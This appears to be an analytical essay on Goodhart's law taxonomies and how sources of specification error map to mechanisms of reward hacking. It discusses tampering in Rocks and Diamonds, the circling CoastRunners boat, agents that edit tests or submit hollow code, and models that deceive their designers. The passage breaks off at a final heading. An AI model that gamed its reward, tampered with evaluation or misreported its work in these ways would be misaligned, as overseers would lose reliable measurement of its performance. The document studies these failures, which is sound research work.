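Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts to raise M and the action breaks the link between M and G. Demski and Garrabrant's example is a person who tries to make it rain by carrying an umbrella. Umbrellas and rain go together only because rain leads people to carry umbrellas.

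The model M = G + X shows the difference between selection and intervention. Among cases where M happens to be 3, the expected G is 1.5. If someone instead picks a case at random and sets its M to 3 without changing G, its expected G is still 0. A score of 3 is normally evidence of a high G because a high G helps produce high scores, but a score set by hand doesn't depend on G, so it isn't evidence of a high G.

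Intervening on G itself would do no harm, since raising G by 1 also raises M by 1. The harm comes from intervening elsewhere, and Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places where a regulator might do so.

**Metric manipulation** is the case just described. Their example is a teacher who changes students' grades, which teaches the students nothing.

**Intermediary intervention** changes a step on the causal path from the goal to the metric. For example, the state of an office floor determines a camera's image, and the image determines the count of visible messes. If a robot hangs a photograph of a clean floor in front of the camera, the count falls to zero and no longer depends on the floor. Whether a case is intermediary intervention or metric manipulation depends on how finely one divides the path. A robot that closes its eyes manipulates the metric if the camera counts as part of the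 metric, but intervenes on an intermediary if the image counts as a separate step.

**Shared cause intervention** changes something that influences both the metric and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two tests with correlated scores and a teacher who trains students' general test-taking skill. Suppose each score is the sum of this skill and an independent error, where the skill and the errors each have a standard deviation of 1, so the correlation between the tests is 0.5. If the teacher raises every student's skill from an average of 0 to exactly 3, the average score on both tests rises by 3, so the goal gains as much as the metric. But the remaining differences in scores come only from the independent errors, so the correlation falls to 0 and the best scorers on one test no longer tend to do better on the other.

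This last form shows that a Goodhart effect can follow a real improvement. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the outcome is not necessarily worse than if nobody had optimized. The danger is in continuing to optimize a metric that is no longer connected to the goal.

Causal Goodhart doesn't require a misunderstanding either. A developer may have a perfectly accurate model of wind speeds and build many windmills where the wind is strongest. The windmills then change the wind, so the old measurements no longer apply.

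Conversely, misunderstanding causes is not enough to produce causal Goodhart. Someone may believe that doing well on one test causes students to do well on the other, when both depend on a common skill. If that person merely selects students with high scores on the first test, those students will still do better than average on the second. Manheim and Garrabrant classify the errors that such false beliefs cause under selection as regressional or extremal. In the example with the trained students, selection fails because everyone now has the same skill. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such a case to extremal Goodhart because the regime has changed.

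### Garrabrant's sampling test

Garrabrant's test for telling causal Goodhart from the other categories follows from this difference. Causal Goodhart disappears when one samples cases that already have a high M instead of intervening to raise M. For example, days when many people carry umbrellas are rainy, but handing out umbrellas does not cause rain.

In the model M = G + X, sampling instead of setting M by hand raises the expected G from 0 to 1.5, not to 3, because the regressional effect remains. Extremal Goodhart also remains under sampling, since points sampled from the far edge of the circle have a high M and a low G. A designer who chooses between finished programs by their scores on a fixed set of test inputs does not face causal Goodhart, because choosing a program does not change how well it works.

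The test's result depends on which cases are in the pool being sampled. Among a thousand ordinary cases in the model, about 17 have an M of 3 or more, and their average G is 1.75. If the pool also contains 17 cases in which somebody set a similarly high M by hand, the average G among all the high scorers drops to about 0.88, even though the designer only sampled.

Reinforcement learning often creates such a pool. To the designer, training resembles selection because it favours behaviours that score well, but some of those behaviours are interventions, such as the robot closing its eyes. The test therefore gives a clear result only when the designer compares the trained robot with high-scoring cases in which nobody, including the robot, interfered with the score.

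### Adversarial Goodhart

In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own goals exploits the regulator's use of M. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two cases by whether the regulator gave the agent a reason to care about M. In adversarial misalignment, the agent pursues its own aims independently and takes the regulator's use of M into account. In a cobra effect, the regulator attaches an incentive to M, and the agent responds to it.

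The model of adversarial misalignment is named after Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more they will corrupt it. The regulator's metric is the goal plus an error, M = G + X. The agent has a different goal, H, and selects cases with high H × X before the regulator makes its own selection.

Suppose a company buys from the supplier with the best quality rating, but some ratings are wrong. The purchasing officer who draws up the shortlist knows which ones, and secretly favours suppliers who pay bribes. The officer lists bribe-payers whose ratings are too high and honest suppliers whose ratings are too low. If half of all suppliers pay bribes, half of those on the shortlist do too, so the list looks unbiased. But when the company picks the top-rated supplier, it tends to choose one whose rating is too high. Most contracts therefore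 go to bribe-payers, even though the officer never changed a rating and the company made the final choice itself.

Cobra effects are named after a possibly untrue story about British officials in colonial India who paid a reward for dead cobras, after which people began to breed them. The rat farms of Hanoi follow the same pattern. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the incentive adds the metric M to the agent's existing goals. The agent then finds and changes another cause of M, one that was constant or unobserved when the regulator chose the metric. If nobody farmed rats before the bounty, the number of tails depended on how many wild rats people caught, until farming added a second source. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a normal cobra effect and classify it as a form of causal Goodhart in which the agent manipulates the metric.

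In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent responds to the incentive by selecting cases without changing what causes them. The agents in the Automated Alignment Researcher did something like this when they shared only their best random seed, which made the regressional effect worse.

In all these cases the adversary breaks the link between M and G by regressional, extremal or causal means, so "adversarial" arguably names an actor rather than a further mechanism. An adversary can also come from the optimization process itself. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a search through a sufficiently rich space of programs is bound to find some that implement adversarial strategies. A weak search would not find them, though, and a program that behaved well until testing was over would go unnoticed even in a strong search.

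Gao and colleagues left this category out of their 2022 analysis because they considered their models too weak to actively manipulate a proxy. They warned that more capable systems might do so and break the trends they had measured. After METR's 2025 findings, researchers can no longer assume that models are too weak to do this.

### Several effects at once

Manheim and Garrabrant write that the four forms "often occur together". This is unsurprising given their definitions, since any proxy with random error produces some regressional Goodhart, whatever other forms are present. For instance, if one of the hundred robots under the ceiling camera deliberately pushes dirt into a blind corner, the contest has a causal effect as well as the regressional one.

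Sometimes two categories seem to describe the same effect. Demski and Garrabrant discuss an agent that takes control of its own reward signal. They suggest that this might be extremal Goodhart, because only actions with extraordinarily high scores interfere with the signal, or causal Goodhart, because the agent's intervention breaks the correlation between the signal and good behaviour. They leave open whether it belongs to one of the four categories, a fifth, or something else.

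According to Demski and Garrabrant, regressional effects tend to appear first as optimization gets stronger, followed by causal, extremal and then adversarial effects. They offer this only as a rough order and give no measurements. This order is most plausible for adversaries that arise from the system's own search. The people of Hanoi, however, could exploit the bounty from the start because they were already capable agents.

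Later authors sometimes depart from the original definitions. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), which applies the categories to AI agents that write code, defines regressional Goodhart as a correlation that holds in training but weakens under optimization pressure. Its example is an agent that is told to make a program fast and, under strong optimization, writes fast code that nobody can maintain. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, this example is closer to extremal Goodhart, because the relation between speed and quality changes at high speeds and random error is not involved.

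The same paper classifies 2,243 recorded runs with hollow implementations as extremal, because they satisfy an automatic check "to the point of pathology". Metric manipulation would be at least as good a label for an agent that makes a check pass without doing the work. The sampling test could help decide between the two labels. If programs written in the ordinary way usually work when they pass the check, the check is unreliable here because agents have learned to produce passes, and the effect is causal. If ordinary programs with unusually high scores are also hollow, the effect is extremal.

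## Does each source of error lead to its own mechanism?

If every source of error led to its own mechanism, a developer who found the fault in a setup would know how optimization exploited it and wouldn't need the sampling test. Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar come close to proposing such a match in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* (2019). They pair gaps in the designer's setup with regressional, extremal and causal Goodhart, hoping that a consistent classification will help researchers find solutions for whole classes of problems.

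### Five levels of specification

Krakovna and Kumar start from an earlier taxonomy with three descriptions of an agent's objective: the ideal one, the one the designer states, and the one an observer could recover from the agent's behaviour. They add two levels in between. For the office-cleaning robot, the five levels might look like this:

- The ideal specification is a perfect description of what the designer wants, including everything that makes an office pleasant to work in.
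- The model specification is the best stand-in that a chosen formalism allows. If the designer describes the office only by the amount of dirt in each room, it is the best reward formula in those terms.
- The design specification is the objective the designer actually states, such as one point for each clean room.
- The implementation specification is the version a machine can execute, including the code of the agent and its environment.
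- The revealed specification is the objective an observer would infer from watching the robot.

The objective can go wrong between any two neighbouring levels. Krakovna and Kumar assign a mechanism to every gap except the last:

| Gap | What goes wrong | Proposed mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal to model | The formalism cannot fully express the goal | Regressional |
| Model to design | The designer states a worse objective than the formalism allows | Extremal |
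| Design to implementation | The running system has flaws that let the agent tamper with the reward | Causal |
| Implementation to revealed | The agent does not do what the running system rewards | None (a robustness problem) |

The gap between model and design corresponds to a reward design error, and the gap between design and implementation corresponds roughly to environment access. An observation limit fits best in the gap between ideal and model, because a formula based on what a camera shows cannot refer to dirt outside the camera's view.

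Robustness problems are not proxy failures, because they can occur when the reward is correct. *AI Safety Gridworlds* uses the term for problems that arise even though the reward is identical to the designer's true measure of performance. In one of its tests, an agent learns to cross a lava lake by a bridge and then faces a lake where the bridge has moved by one cell. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes a related failure, in which a system remains capable in new situations but pursues an undesired goal.

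### The boat that never finishes

In the video game CoastRunners, boats race around a course, but players score by hitting targets along the route and are not directly rewarded for progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that researchers trained on this score, assuming the score would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet scored on average 20% more than human players.

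Krakovna and Kumar place this failure between model and design. Following the course is a local maximum of the score, so small changes to a good racing route do not raise it. In their account, the global maximum is a completely different behaviour, circling in the lagoon. They classify the effect as extremal Goodhart by change of regime, because the agent has left the domain for which the designers intended the reward. A higher score usually goes with better progress among boats that race, but not for a boat that circles.

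A later account by Krakovna and colleagues supports this choice of source. They trace the failure to reward shaping, which gives an agent some reward on the way to the final outcome so that it learns faster. Shaping can change which behaviour is best unless the rewards are "potential-based", meaning that each state has a value and the agent is rewarded only for changes in that value. A boat that kept returning to the same state would gain nothing overall from such rewards (ignoring any discounting of later rewards). A better reward was therefore available within the same formalism.

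The simplified boat race in *AI Safety Gridworlds* differs in that the intended behaviour ties for the highest reward. The agent gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, so stepping back and forth over a single tile earns as much as sailing around the track. Krakovna and Kumar describe this pattern under side effects, where the reward doesn't depend on something the designer cares about, such as whether a robot breaks a vase. They classify side effects as extremal too, but under the model insufficiency subtype. The change in payoffs therefore changes the boat race's subtype, but its main category stays the same, as the mapping predicts.

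### Rocks and Diamonds

Krakovna and Kumar's example of tampering is an environment called Rocks and Diamonds, in which an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. In the version DeepMind published with the *AI Safety Gridworlds* code in 2019, the standard level has one diamond and three rocks. Two switches on the floor determine the reward for each kind of object. At the start, a diamond in the goal area adds 1 point per step and a rock subtracts 1 point, as the designer wants. But the agent can flip a switch by walking over it.

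An agent that leaves the switches alone can earn at most 1 point per step. If it flips the rock switch and gets all four objects into the goal area, it earns 4 points per step, but its true performance is 1 − 3 = −2.

Krakovna and Kumar describe the structure as G → M ← W. The goal G normally determines the proxy M, but the agent can also change M through W, a variable unrelated to G. Here W is the setting of the switches. In other systems it could be the human feedback that trains a reward model, or the function that determines what the agent observes. The designer stated the right objective, so the error occurs between design and implementation, and the effect is causal.

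Experiments support this reading. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter used a version in which the agent can change the rules by pushing words around, as in the puzzle game Baba Is You. A standard reinforcement learning agent quickly learned to get more reward by tampering. A second agent, which chose its actions according to the reward rule currently in force, did not tamper. It collected less reward but did much better at the diamond task. Both agents had the same environment and the same correct initial reward, so the standard agent did worse at the task because it changed the rule.

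### Selection and control

To explain why sources and mechanisms might match, Krakovna and Kumar draw on Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019). A selection process, such as an algorithm that searches for good settings of a neural network, tries many options, gets feedback on each and outputs one. A control process, such as the guidance of a heat-seeking missile, follows only one path, and each decision affects which options remain.

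Krakovna and Kumar consider regressional and extremal Goodhart more relevant to selection, and causal Goodhart more relevant to control. They add that selection generates the design specification, while control generates the revealed specification. Faults in the design specification should therefore lead to regressional and extremal effects, and faults that emerge later should lead to causal effects.

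The claim about the design is the weak step. A Goodhart effect comes from whatever process optimizes the proxy, and the designers who chose the CoastRunners score were not optimizing it. Training selected behaviours by their score, and the trained agent then controlled a boat. Both happened after the designers chose the reward, so how they chose it does not determine which effect follows.

Demski also doubts that selection and control can be cleanly separated. Engineers often build good controllers by searching through many candidates, and a chess program, which plays each game only once, searches through many possible moves before making one. Demski suggests that selection and control may be two kinds of analysis more than two kinds of object, in which case a researcher can analyse the same boat as either.

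### The line between regressional and extremal

Krakovna and Kumar are unsure whether the model specification separates regressional from extremal effects. A poorly chosen formalism can deviate systematically from the ideal, and systematic errors can produce extremal Goodhart.

In the invented example about answer length, quality rises with length and later falls. Suppose the designer's formalism allows only straight lines, and the designer states the line that best fits answers of up to 100 words. The formalism allows no better objective for those answers, so the error lies entirely between ideal and model. But the line keeps rising, so optimizing it produces answers that are far too long. The mapping predicts a regressional effect, but the actual effect is extremal.

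The opposite mismatch is also easy to construct. Suppose the formalism is a list with a separate score for each answer. Such a list could express the goal exactly, but the designer fills it in from noisy ratings. The error is then between model and design, which the mapping pairs with an extremal effect. But choosing the highest-scoring answer produces regressional Goodhart, because that answer's rating is probably too high.

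Krakovna and Kumar's account of regressional Goodhart also applies too widely. They say it occurs when the proxy's maximum is not exactly at the goal's maximum, so that optimization selects for the difference between the two. This is also true of the boat race. Since any inexact metric produces some regressional Goodhart, the effect is hard to attribute to any one gap.

### Mechanisms without a gap of their own

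Adversarial Goodhart does not correspond to a single source of error. Krakovna and Kumar conclude that it can arise anywhere between the ideal and the implementation, because an adversary can exploit any difference between proxy and goal. This matters less if "adversarial" describes an actor who works through the other three mechanisms, but a developer who discovers an adversary still has to find out which difference it exploited.

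The robustness gap raises a similar difficulty. Krakovna and Kumar say it includes mesa-optimization, in which training produces a model that is itself an optimizer with its own objective. They treat this objective as a proxy for the one the designers intended, and find that the difference can take any of the four Goodhart forms. For example, an objective that is only approximately right corresponds to regressional Goodhart, and a model that deceives its designers corresponds to adversarial Goodhart.

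### Is tampering always causal?

The match between tampering and causal Goodhart looks strongest, but it is partly true by definition. Krakovna and Kumar define tampering as an intervention on a variable that affects M without involving G, which is also their definition of a causal effect. An independent test would have to identify the fault from the setup alone, without using the agent's later behavior.

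A broad reading of the definition also covers the boat. Driving around the course normally leads a player to hit targets, which raises the score. The circling boat hits targets without making progress, so it too acts on a variable that affects M without involving G. The boat race falls outside the causal category only if that category is limited to interference with the reward process itself.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, draw the line there and do not count gaming a reward function as tampering. But they acknowledge that a standard mathematical description of an environment doesn't determine whether an agent has tampered, because someone first has to interpret part of the environment as the reward function. If the designers of Rocks and Diamonds had described the switches as ordinary features of the game, flipping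 them would be a way of scoring, like circling in the lagoon.

The narrow definition creates a problem for faults between design and implementation, where the mapping predicts a causal effect. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground by exploiting a bug in the simulator. The bug is such a fault because the implementation specification includes the environment's code. But the robot did not interfere with its reward process. If it was rewarded for distance covered, the effect was extremal, because moving forward no longer correlated with walking.

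The mapping therefore fails for the boat under the broad definition and for the sliding robot under the narrow one, so neither definition fits both cases.

In a 2021 revision of the paper by Everitt and colleagues, the reward in Rocks and Diamonds initially favours rocks by mistake, and a user corrects it if the agent passes by. One agent plans ahead to protect its current reward, so it avoids both the user and the switches and gathers rocks. Avoiding the user counts as tampering, but it would do no harm if the initial reward were right. The failure therefore needs both a reward design error and environment access, which the mapping pairs with different mechanisms.

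### Later ways of drawing the line

LessWrong forum posts linked to the mapping until at least 2023, but later classifications do not consistently follow it. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues treated the boat race, simulator bugs and reward tampering as specification gaming, a term the 2019 mapping had reserved for faults between model and design.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) draws a distinction similar to the one between gaming and tampering. In its "Goodhart regime", the evaluation stays fixed and an agent shifts effort towards whatever the evaluation covers. In its "Campbell regime", the agent makes the evaluation less effective by producing work that is harder to assess accurately, without changing the evaluator's code. The paper's results about the Campbell regime are conjectures, but the scenario is a plausible exception to the mapping. The source of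 error would be an observation limit, since the evaluator can only judge what it understands, but the mechanism would be causal because the agent acts on the evaluation.

Wang and colleagues depart further from the mapping from sources to mechanisms. They describe long-winded answers, flattery of the user, unfaithful reasoning and tampering with the evaluator as different strategies for exploiting the same gap between proxy reward and true objective, so on their view tampering doesn't need a separate gap.

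### An exact match or a tendency

If each source of error always led to its own mechanism, one of the two lists would be redundant. A developer who found a reward design error could predict an extremal effect before training began, and one who observed a causal effect would know to look for the error in the implementation. A table crossing the three sources with the three mechanisms would have cases in only three of its nine cells. Each source and its mechanism would also share a set of remedies. Krakovna and Kumar associate faults in the stated objective with methods that take the proxy less literally, and tampering with methods that remove the agent's incentive to interfere.

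The exceptions rule out an exact match, but some sources of error may still tend to lead to particular mechanisms. Environment access gives an agent something to intervene on, so causal effects should be more common where it exists. One common reward design error is a formula that works on familiar cases but fails on unfamiliar ones, which naturally leads to extremal effects. The link between the ideal-model gap and regressional Goodhart is much weaker, because random error can enter at any level. Krakovna and Kumar argue from definitions and chosen examples, so they cannot establish how strong these tendencies are.

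Labeling the mechanism would still be of some use even if the source strongly predicted it. Suppose the source correctly predicted the mechanism in 90 of 100 failures. Recording the mechanism would add nothing in those 90 cases, but in the other ten, a developer who relied on the source alone would expect the wrong effect and might choose the wrong remedy. For example, a developer who assumed that the sliding robot had tampered with its reward might lock down the scoring code, which would not stop the sliding.

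## Can every source of error occur with every mechanism?

A few failures are exceptions to Krakovna and Kumar's mapping, but they don't establish whether every source of error can occur with every mechanism. One way to find out is to try to construct a failure for each of the twelve pairs of three sources and four Goodhart categories.

The cases in the table below are all invented. They are variants of the cleaning robot from Amodei and colleagues, and each row has a different fault in the setup:

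- For the observation limit, the designer rewards a clean floor, but a single imperfect camera judges it.
- For the reward design error, an accurate meter measures how much bleach the robot uses, and the designer rewards that amount.
- For environment access, the reward rule is right and the cameras see everything, but the counter that stores the score hangs on a wall within the robot's reach.

| | Regressional | Extremal | Causal | Adversarial |
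|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation limit | The camera misreads some spots at random, and the top-scoring robot was partly lucky | More water gives a cleaner floor until the floor floods and glare hides the dirt | The robot covers the lens | A waste contractor dumps rubbish where the camera never looks |
| Reward design error | The robot that uses the most bleach cleans a lot but is also wasteful | More bleach cleans better until the fumes make the office unusable | The robot pours bleach down the drain | A firm that sells both robots and bleach builds a robot with a leaking tank |
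| Environment access | Robots knock the counter by accident, and the winner had lucky knocks | Faster scrubbing cleans better until the vibration pushes up the count | The robot types in a high score | The robot's maker, whose pay depends on the score, sends an update that makes the robot type in a high one |

### Natural and strained combinations

The observation limit fits all four columns easily, though the covered lens is not a pure case. A robot that can cover the lens can reach the camera, so its designer has also left it some environment access. Amodei and colleagues mention a purer case, in which the robot covers the messes with something opaque and leaves the camera untouched. The robot hand that hovered between a camera and an object is a real failure of this kind.

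An experiment by Bird and Layzell, which Dharna and colleagues retell, is a real counterpart to the flooded floor. Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best designs so far, to look for a circuit that oscillates steadily 25,000 times a second. The scoring program sampled each circuit's output for only 2 milliseconds. The search produced a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers. These signals were stable enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a near-perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that the frequency fluctuated rapidly.

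A longer sample would probably have shown that the circuit was not a steady oscillator, so the source of error was at least partly an observation limit. The scoring program also rewarded any strong output, even noise, which is a reward design error. The mechanism looks extremal, because the search reached unusual circuits for which a high score no longer indicated a steady oscillator.

The bleach row also has natural examples. Even a perfectly accurate bleach meter can produce regressional Goodhart, because robots differ in how much bleach they use per mess, and this variation acts as the error X. The robot that uses the most bleach will probably both clean and waste more than average. Causal effects are as easy to find. Besides the robot that pours bleach down the drain, Amodei and colleagues imagine one that earns reward for cleaning up messes and deliberately makes more of them.

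For the extremal cell, Dharna and colleagues describe agents that play the dungeon game NetHack. Winning is so rare that agents can learn almost nothing from it, so developers commonly train them on the game's score instead. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and kept killing monsters. Killing monsters usually accompanies progress through the dungeon, but not when an agent does little else.

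The third row is less even. Environment access with causal Goodhart is the central case, since the danger of leaving a counter within reach is that the robot will use it to raise its score. Environment access with regressional Goodhart is strained. Suppose the robots' true scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each robot knocks the counter 25 times while mopping beneath it, and each knock is equally likely to add or remove a point. The knocks add random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, so true scores account for 100/125, or 80%, of the variance in recorded scores. A robot with a recorded score 20 points above average therefore has an expected true score only 16 points above average.

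Choosing the top scorer even favours clumsy robots. Knocking the counter adds nothing to a robot's score on average, but a robot that knocks it 100 times is more than four times as likely to finish 30 points above average as one that knocks it 25 times.

This is a regressional effect, but a developer would more naturally call the counter a noisy instrument than say that the robot had access to its reward. The effect can also easily become causal. If knocks from the left add points more often than they remove them, training will reinforce knocking from the left.

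The extremal cell in this row is plausible but hard to separate from the causal cell next to it. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained a small controller to play the video game Doom inside a neural network that imitated the game. The controller found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting fireballs and could even extinguish fireballs that had begun to form. Ha and Schmidhuber explained that such a strategy usually fails in the real game because it leads to situations unlike the training data, where the network is wrong, which is an extremal effect. They also noted that the controller could access and manipulate the network's hidden internal states, which ordinary players never see, and this suggests a causal effect.

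In the adversarial cell, the robot's reach matters only if the adversary acts through the robot. The maker's update does this, so moving the counter out of the robot's reach would prevent the failure. Moving it wouldn't help if the maker sent a technician to change the count by hand. Manheim calls this kind of attack goal co-option, in which an opponent who controls the system that the victim runs or relies on can change the victim's reward function, its outputs or the labels it learns from.

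### Three meanings of independence

All twelve cells can therefore be filled, though at least one only awkwardly. But calling the two classifications "independent" could mean that every combination is possible, that knowing the source does not help predict the mechanism across real failures, or that each classification can be defined without using the other.

Finding an example of every combination of source and mechanism is not enough to establish that the two classifications are orthogonal, because one may still predict the other. For example, people can measure weight without measuring height, and two people of the same height can have very different weights, yet height predicts weight fairly well.

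The twelve cases support independence in the sense that every combination is possible, but that is an easy standard to meet. Anyone could also fill a table that crossed the mechanisms with the robot's colour. An author can nearly always invent a detail that makes an unlikely combination work, as with the knocked counter, and the table doesn't show how often such details occur in practice.

### Does the source predict the mechanism in real cases?

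How well a failure's source predicts its mechanism depends on how often the two occur together. Suppose that, of 100 real failures, 30 involve environment access and 40 are causal. If source and mechanism were unrelated, about 12 failures would have both labels. If 27 had both, learning that a failure involved environment access would raise the probability that it was causal from 40% to 90%.

Rare combinations require far more data. If a fifth of all failures had a certain source and a tenth had a certain mechanism, a researcher would need 250 failures to expect five with both. Five is a common minimum for the standard statistical test.

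A non-exhaustive search found no collection that labels failures by both source and mechanism. In 2019, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* proposed sorting existing examples into the Goodhart categories, which would label them only by mechanism. The examples would come from a public list of specification gaming by AI systems, an encyclopaedia article on perverse incentives among people, and a paper on trained systems that develop objectives of their own.

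The closest resource may be *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking in language models. It combines parts of eleven public datasets into 92,761 rows. Each row records whether the response was a hack, which of six categories of behaviour it belonged to, how the original researchers obtained and verified it, which model wrote it, and whether that model used tools over several steps. No field gives the designer's fault or the mechanism of divergence.

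The six behaviour categories can't replace these labels. Quan and colleagues define reward tampering as directly modifying whatever computes the reward, which implies environment access and a causal effect. Counting those rows would show a perfect association between source and mechanism only because of that definition. Their evaluation gaming category has the opposite problem, since it combines memorized answers, edited tests and stolen answer keys, which can have different sources.

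Other classifications also mix the two questions. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses logs of commands and file changes to sort runs into six categories. It defines tampering as modifying code or other parts of the evaluation to change what is measured instead of improving the solution. This definition covers both what the agent could reach and how the score diverged from the goal. When a run fits several categories, a fixed order of precedence determines the primary one, so patterns in counts of primary categories would partly reflect this order. Wang and colleagues put rewritten tests, tampered rewards and tricks with camera angles in a single class, which prevents a comparison between environment access and observation limits.

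Even with careful labels, these collections would not be a fair sample. Of the 5,021 open-ended examples that Quan and colleagues used to test detectors, 2,261 concern output style and only 43 concern exploitation of the environment. The difference reflects what earlier researchers chose to collect, not how often each kind of failure occurs. Some of them also deliberately elicited the behaviour.

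Regressional failures will be especially scarce in any such collection. If the best of a hundred robots is slightly worse than its score suggested, the result is not surprising. Dharna and colleagues selected anecdotes for their surprising behaviour, and Quan and colleagues collected responses that exploit an evaluation. A response that honestly attempts the task and gets a lucky score would presumably count as clean.

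Every inexact proxy produces some regressional Goodhart, whatever the source of error. It is therefore more useful to ask which mechanism caused most of the damage, but a description of what the agent did is not enough to answer that.

The association may also change as AI systems do. When Garrabrant introduced the categories in *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), he could not think of a good example of causal Goodhart in AI, which he explained by saying that most AI did not act in environments where it would be a problem. A table of failures from that time might have listed almost no causal ones, but it would now include many from agents that edit their own tests. A result for image classifiers or game-playing programs may therefore not apply to agents that write and run code.

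It hasn't been shown that source and mechanism are independent in the sense that knowing the source doesn't help predict the mechanism. For environment access they probably aren't, because access produces a regressional failure only if the agent doesn't systematically benefit from it. Observation limits and reward design errors fit several mechanisms without such contrived conditions, so knowing that one of them is the source may help much less in predicting the mechanism.

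### Where the definitions overlap

The definitions also keep the two classifications from being fully independent. Manheim and Garrabrant say that a proxy may be too simple, and so lead to extremal Goodhart, because there were too few observations to reveal the true relation or because someone preferred a simpler measure. Both reasons describe the setup before optimization begins, so they are sources of error. One of their examples of a change of regime, a wind gauge that reads too low in very strong winds, is also an observation limit.

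Regressional Goodhart has a similar overlap between mechanism and source. In his 2018 paper on multiple agents, Manheim gives measurement error as an example of the noise that causes it. Someone who labels a failure by its mechanism may therefore have partly classified it by source without noticing.

The source list also overlaps with the list of mechanisms. Some entries in the 2016 list describe optimization, and the definition of environment access mentions what the agent can change, which is close to describing an intervention. A developer can reduce the second overlap by listing the devices and files within the agent's reach before training, without considering whether the agent will use them. For extremal Goodhart, the remedy is to keep the main definition, in which optimization reaches a region where the old relation fails, and to record separately why the designer's proxy was wrong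 there. This would partly move the distinction between model insufficiency and change of regime to the list of sources.

Classifying source and mechanism separately is useful because the same mistake can lead to different mechanisms. For instance, the effect of a false belief about causes, which is a source of error, depends on whether the regulator optimizes by intervening or only by selecting.

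Manheim and Garrabrant make a similar point about a regulator who overlooks an additional cause of the metric. For instance, the robot's designer may forget that sunlight affects how clean a floor looks to the camera. This same oversight can lead to three different failures. If sunlight varies in the same way as the random error the designer already assumed, it makes the regressional effect worse. If its distribution is different, the designer's model is insufficient. If its effect is nonlinear, as when sunlight matters only on a flooded floor, there is a change of regime.

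In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz offers a competing view, that all Goodhart problems come from misunderstanding how an intervention, a target and its measurement affect one another. The misunderstanding may concern which variables influence which, the form of that influence, or the distribution of the random components. Causal Goodhart is then a mistake about which variables influence which, and extremal Goodhart is a special case of a mistake about the form of the influence. On this view, a mechanism is a kind of error, so it makes little sense to classify errors on a separate axis.

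The sunlight example is a problem for this view, though. A full description of the designer's mistake would include the true effect of sunlight, which determines what optimization could do. But the designer doesn't have that description. Someone inspecting the setup can discover that the designer did not account for sunlight without knowing whether its effect is linear. The two axes are easier to separate if the source of error includes only what people can discover in the setup, rather than everything false in the designer's beliefs.

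### Adversarial Goodhart names an actor

Mateusz treats adversarial Goodhart differently from the causal and extremal kinds, as a special case of the environment changing after someone learns about it and before they act. This describes how a belief became wrong, not which part of it was wrong.

The original definitions also suggest that the adversarial category is based on a different criterion from the other three. Manheim and Garrabrant write that other agents create Goodhart effects "following any of the earlier paradigms", meaning regressional, extremal and causal. In their example of the teacher who changes grades, they call the change metric manipulation if the teacher is the regulator, but they add in a footnote that it is a different case if the teacher is an agent. The change to the grades could be identical in both cases, with only the teacher's role differing.

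Later in 2018, Manheim gave what he called a complete list of the ways optimization by a single agent can fail. It contains regressional effects, the two forms of extremal effects, and causal effects, but no adversarial effects. He wrote that other agents can "stumble into or intentionally exploit" these failures. He repeated the point in a 2019 reply to *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, explaining that all failures involving several agents are single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

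The adversarial column of the table therefore contains other mechanisms. Suppose a vendor wants to sell a poor robot to a company that buys whichever robot gets the best camera score. The vendor could test a hundred identical robots and submit the luckiest (regressional), tune the robot to flood the floor (extremal), or teach it to throw a sheet over each mess (causal). All three strategies are adversarial, so that label doesn't distinguish them.

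A training method called PAIRED also shows, in a real system, that a failure can be both adversarial, which describes who caused it, and causal, which describes how it happened. Dharna and colleagues explain that one program generates tasks for two agents, the antagonist and the protagonist, and earns reward when the antagonist does much better. The difference in their scores is a proxy for how far the protagonist falls short of the best possible performance, which is rarely available for comparison. When Dennis and colleagues tried the method on a robotics task, the program seemed to recognize which agent it was dealing with and made the task physically harder for the protagonist. This increased the difference in scores for reasons that didn't reflect the protagonist's skill.

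The boundary of the adversarial category is also unclear in reinforcement learning. Training a robot with a reward arguably sets up a cobra effect, because the reward is an incentive to raise M by any means. On that reading, the robot that covers its lens is already an adversary, and the causal and adversarial columns contain the same case. The table keeps them apart only because all the adversaries in it are people or firms.

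*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* raises the related objection that most of the categories are statistical but the adversarial one is defined in terms of agents, which makes it hard to show that the categories are mutually exclusive and cover every case. The post's author eventually accepted this mixture as perhaps the best anyone can realistically do.

Garrabrant calls adversarial Goodhart the primary mechanism behind Goodhart's original law, which is an argument for keeping the category. Financial institutions did break the regularities that Goodhart had in mind, but an explanation of the law still has to include how they did it. Information about the actor is also valuable because a vendor will look for a new trick when the company changes its test, whereas random camera error will not change in response.

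A separate label for the actor would keep this information. Researchers would then record one of three sources, one of three mechanisms, and whether an adversary was involved, which gives eighteen combinations. The label would also apply to cases where an adversary merely worsens an existing effect.

### Failures without a designer's error

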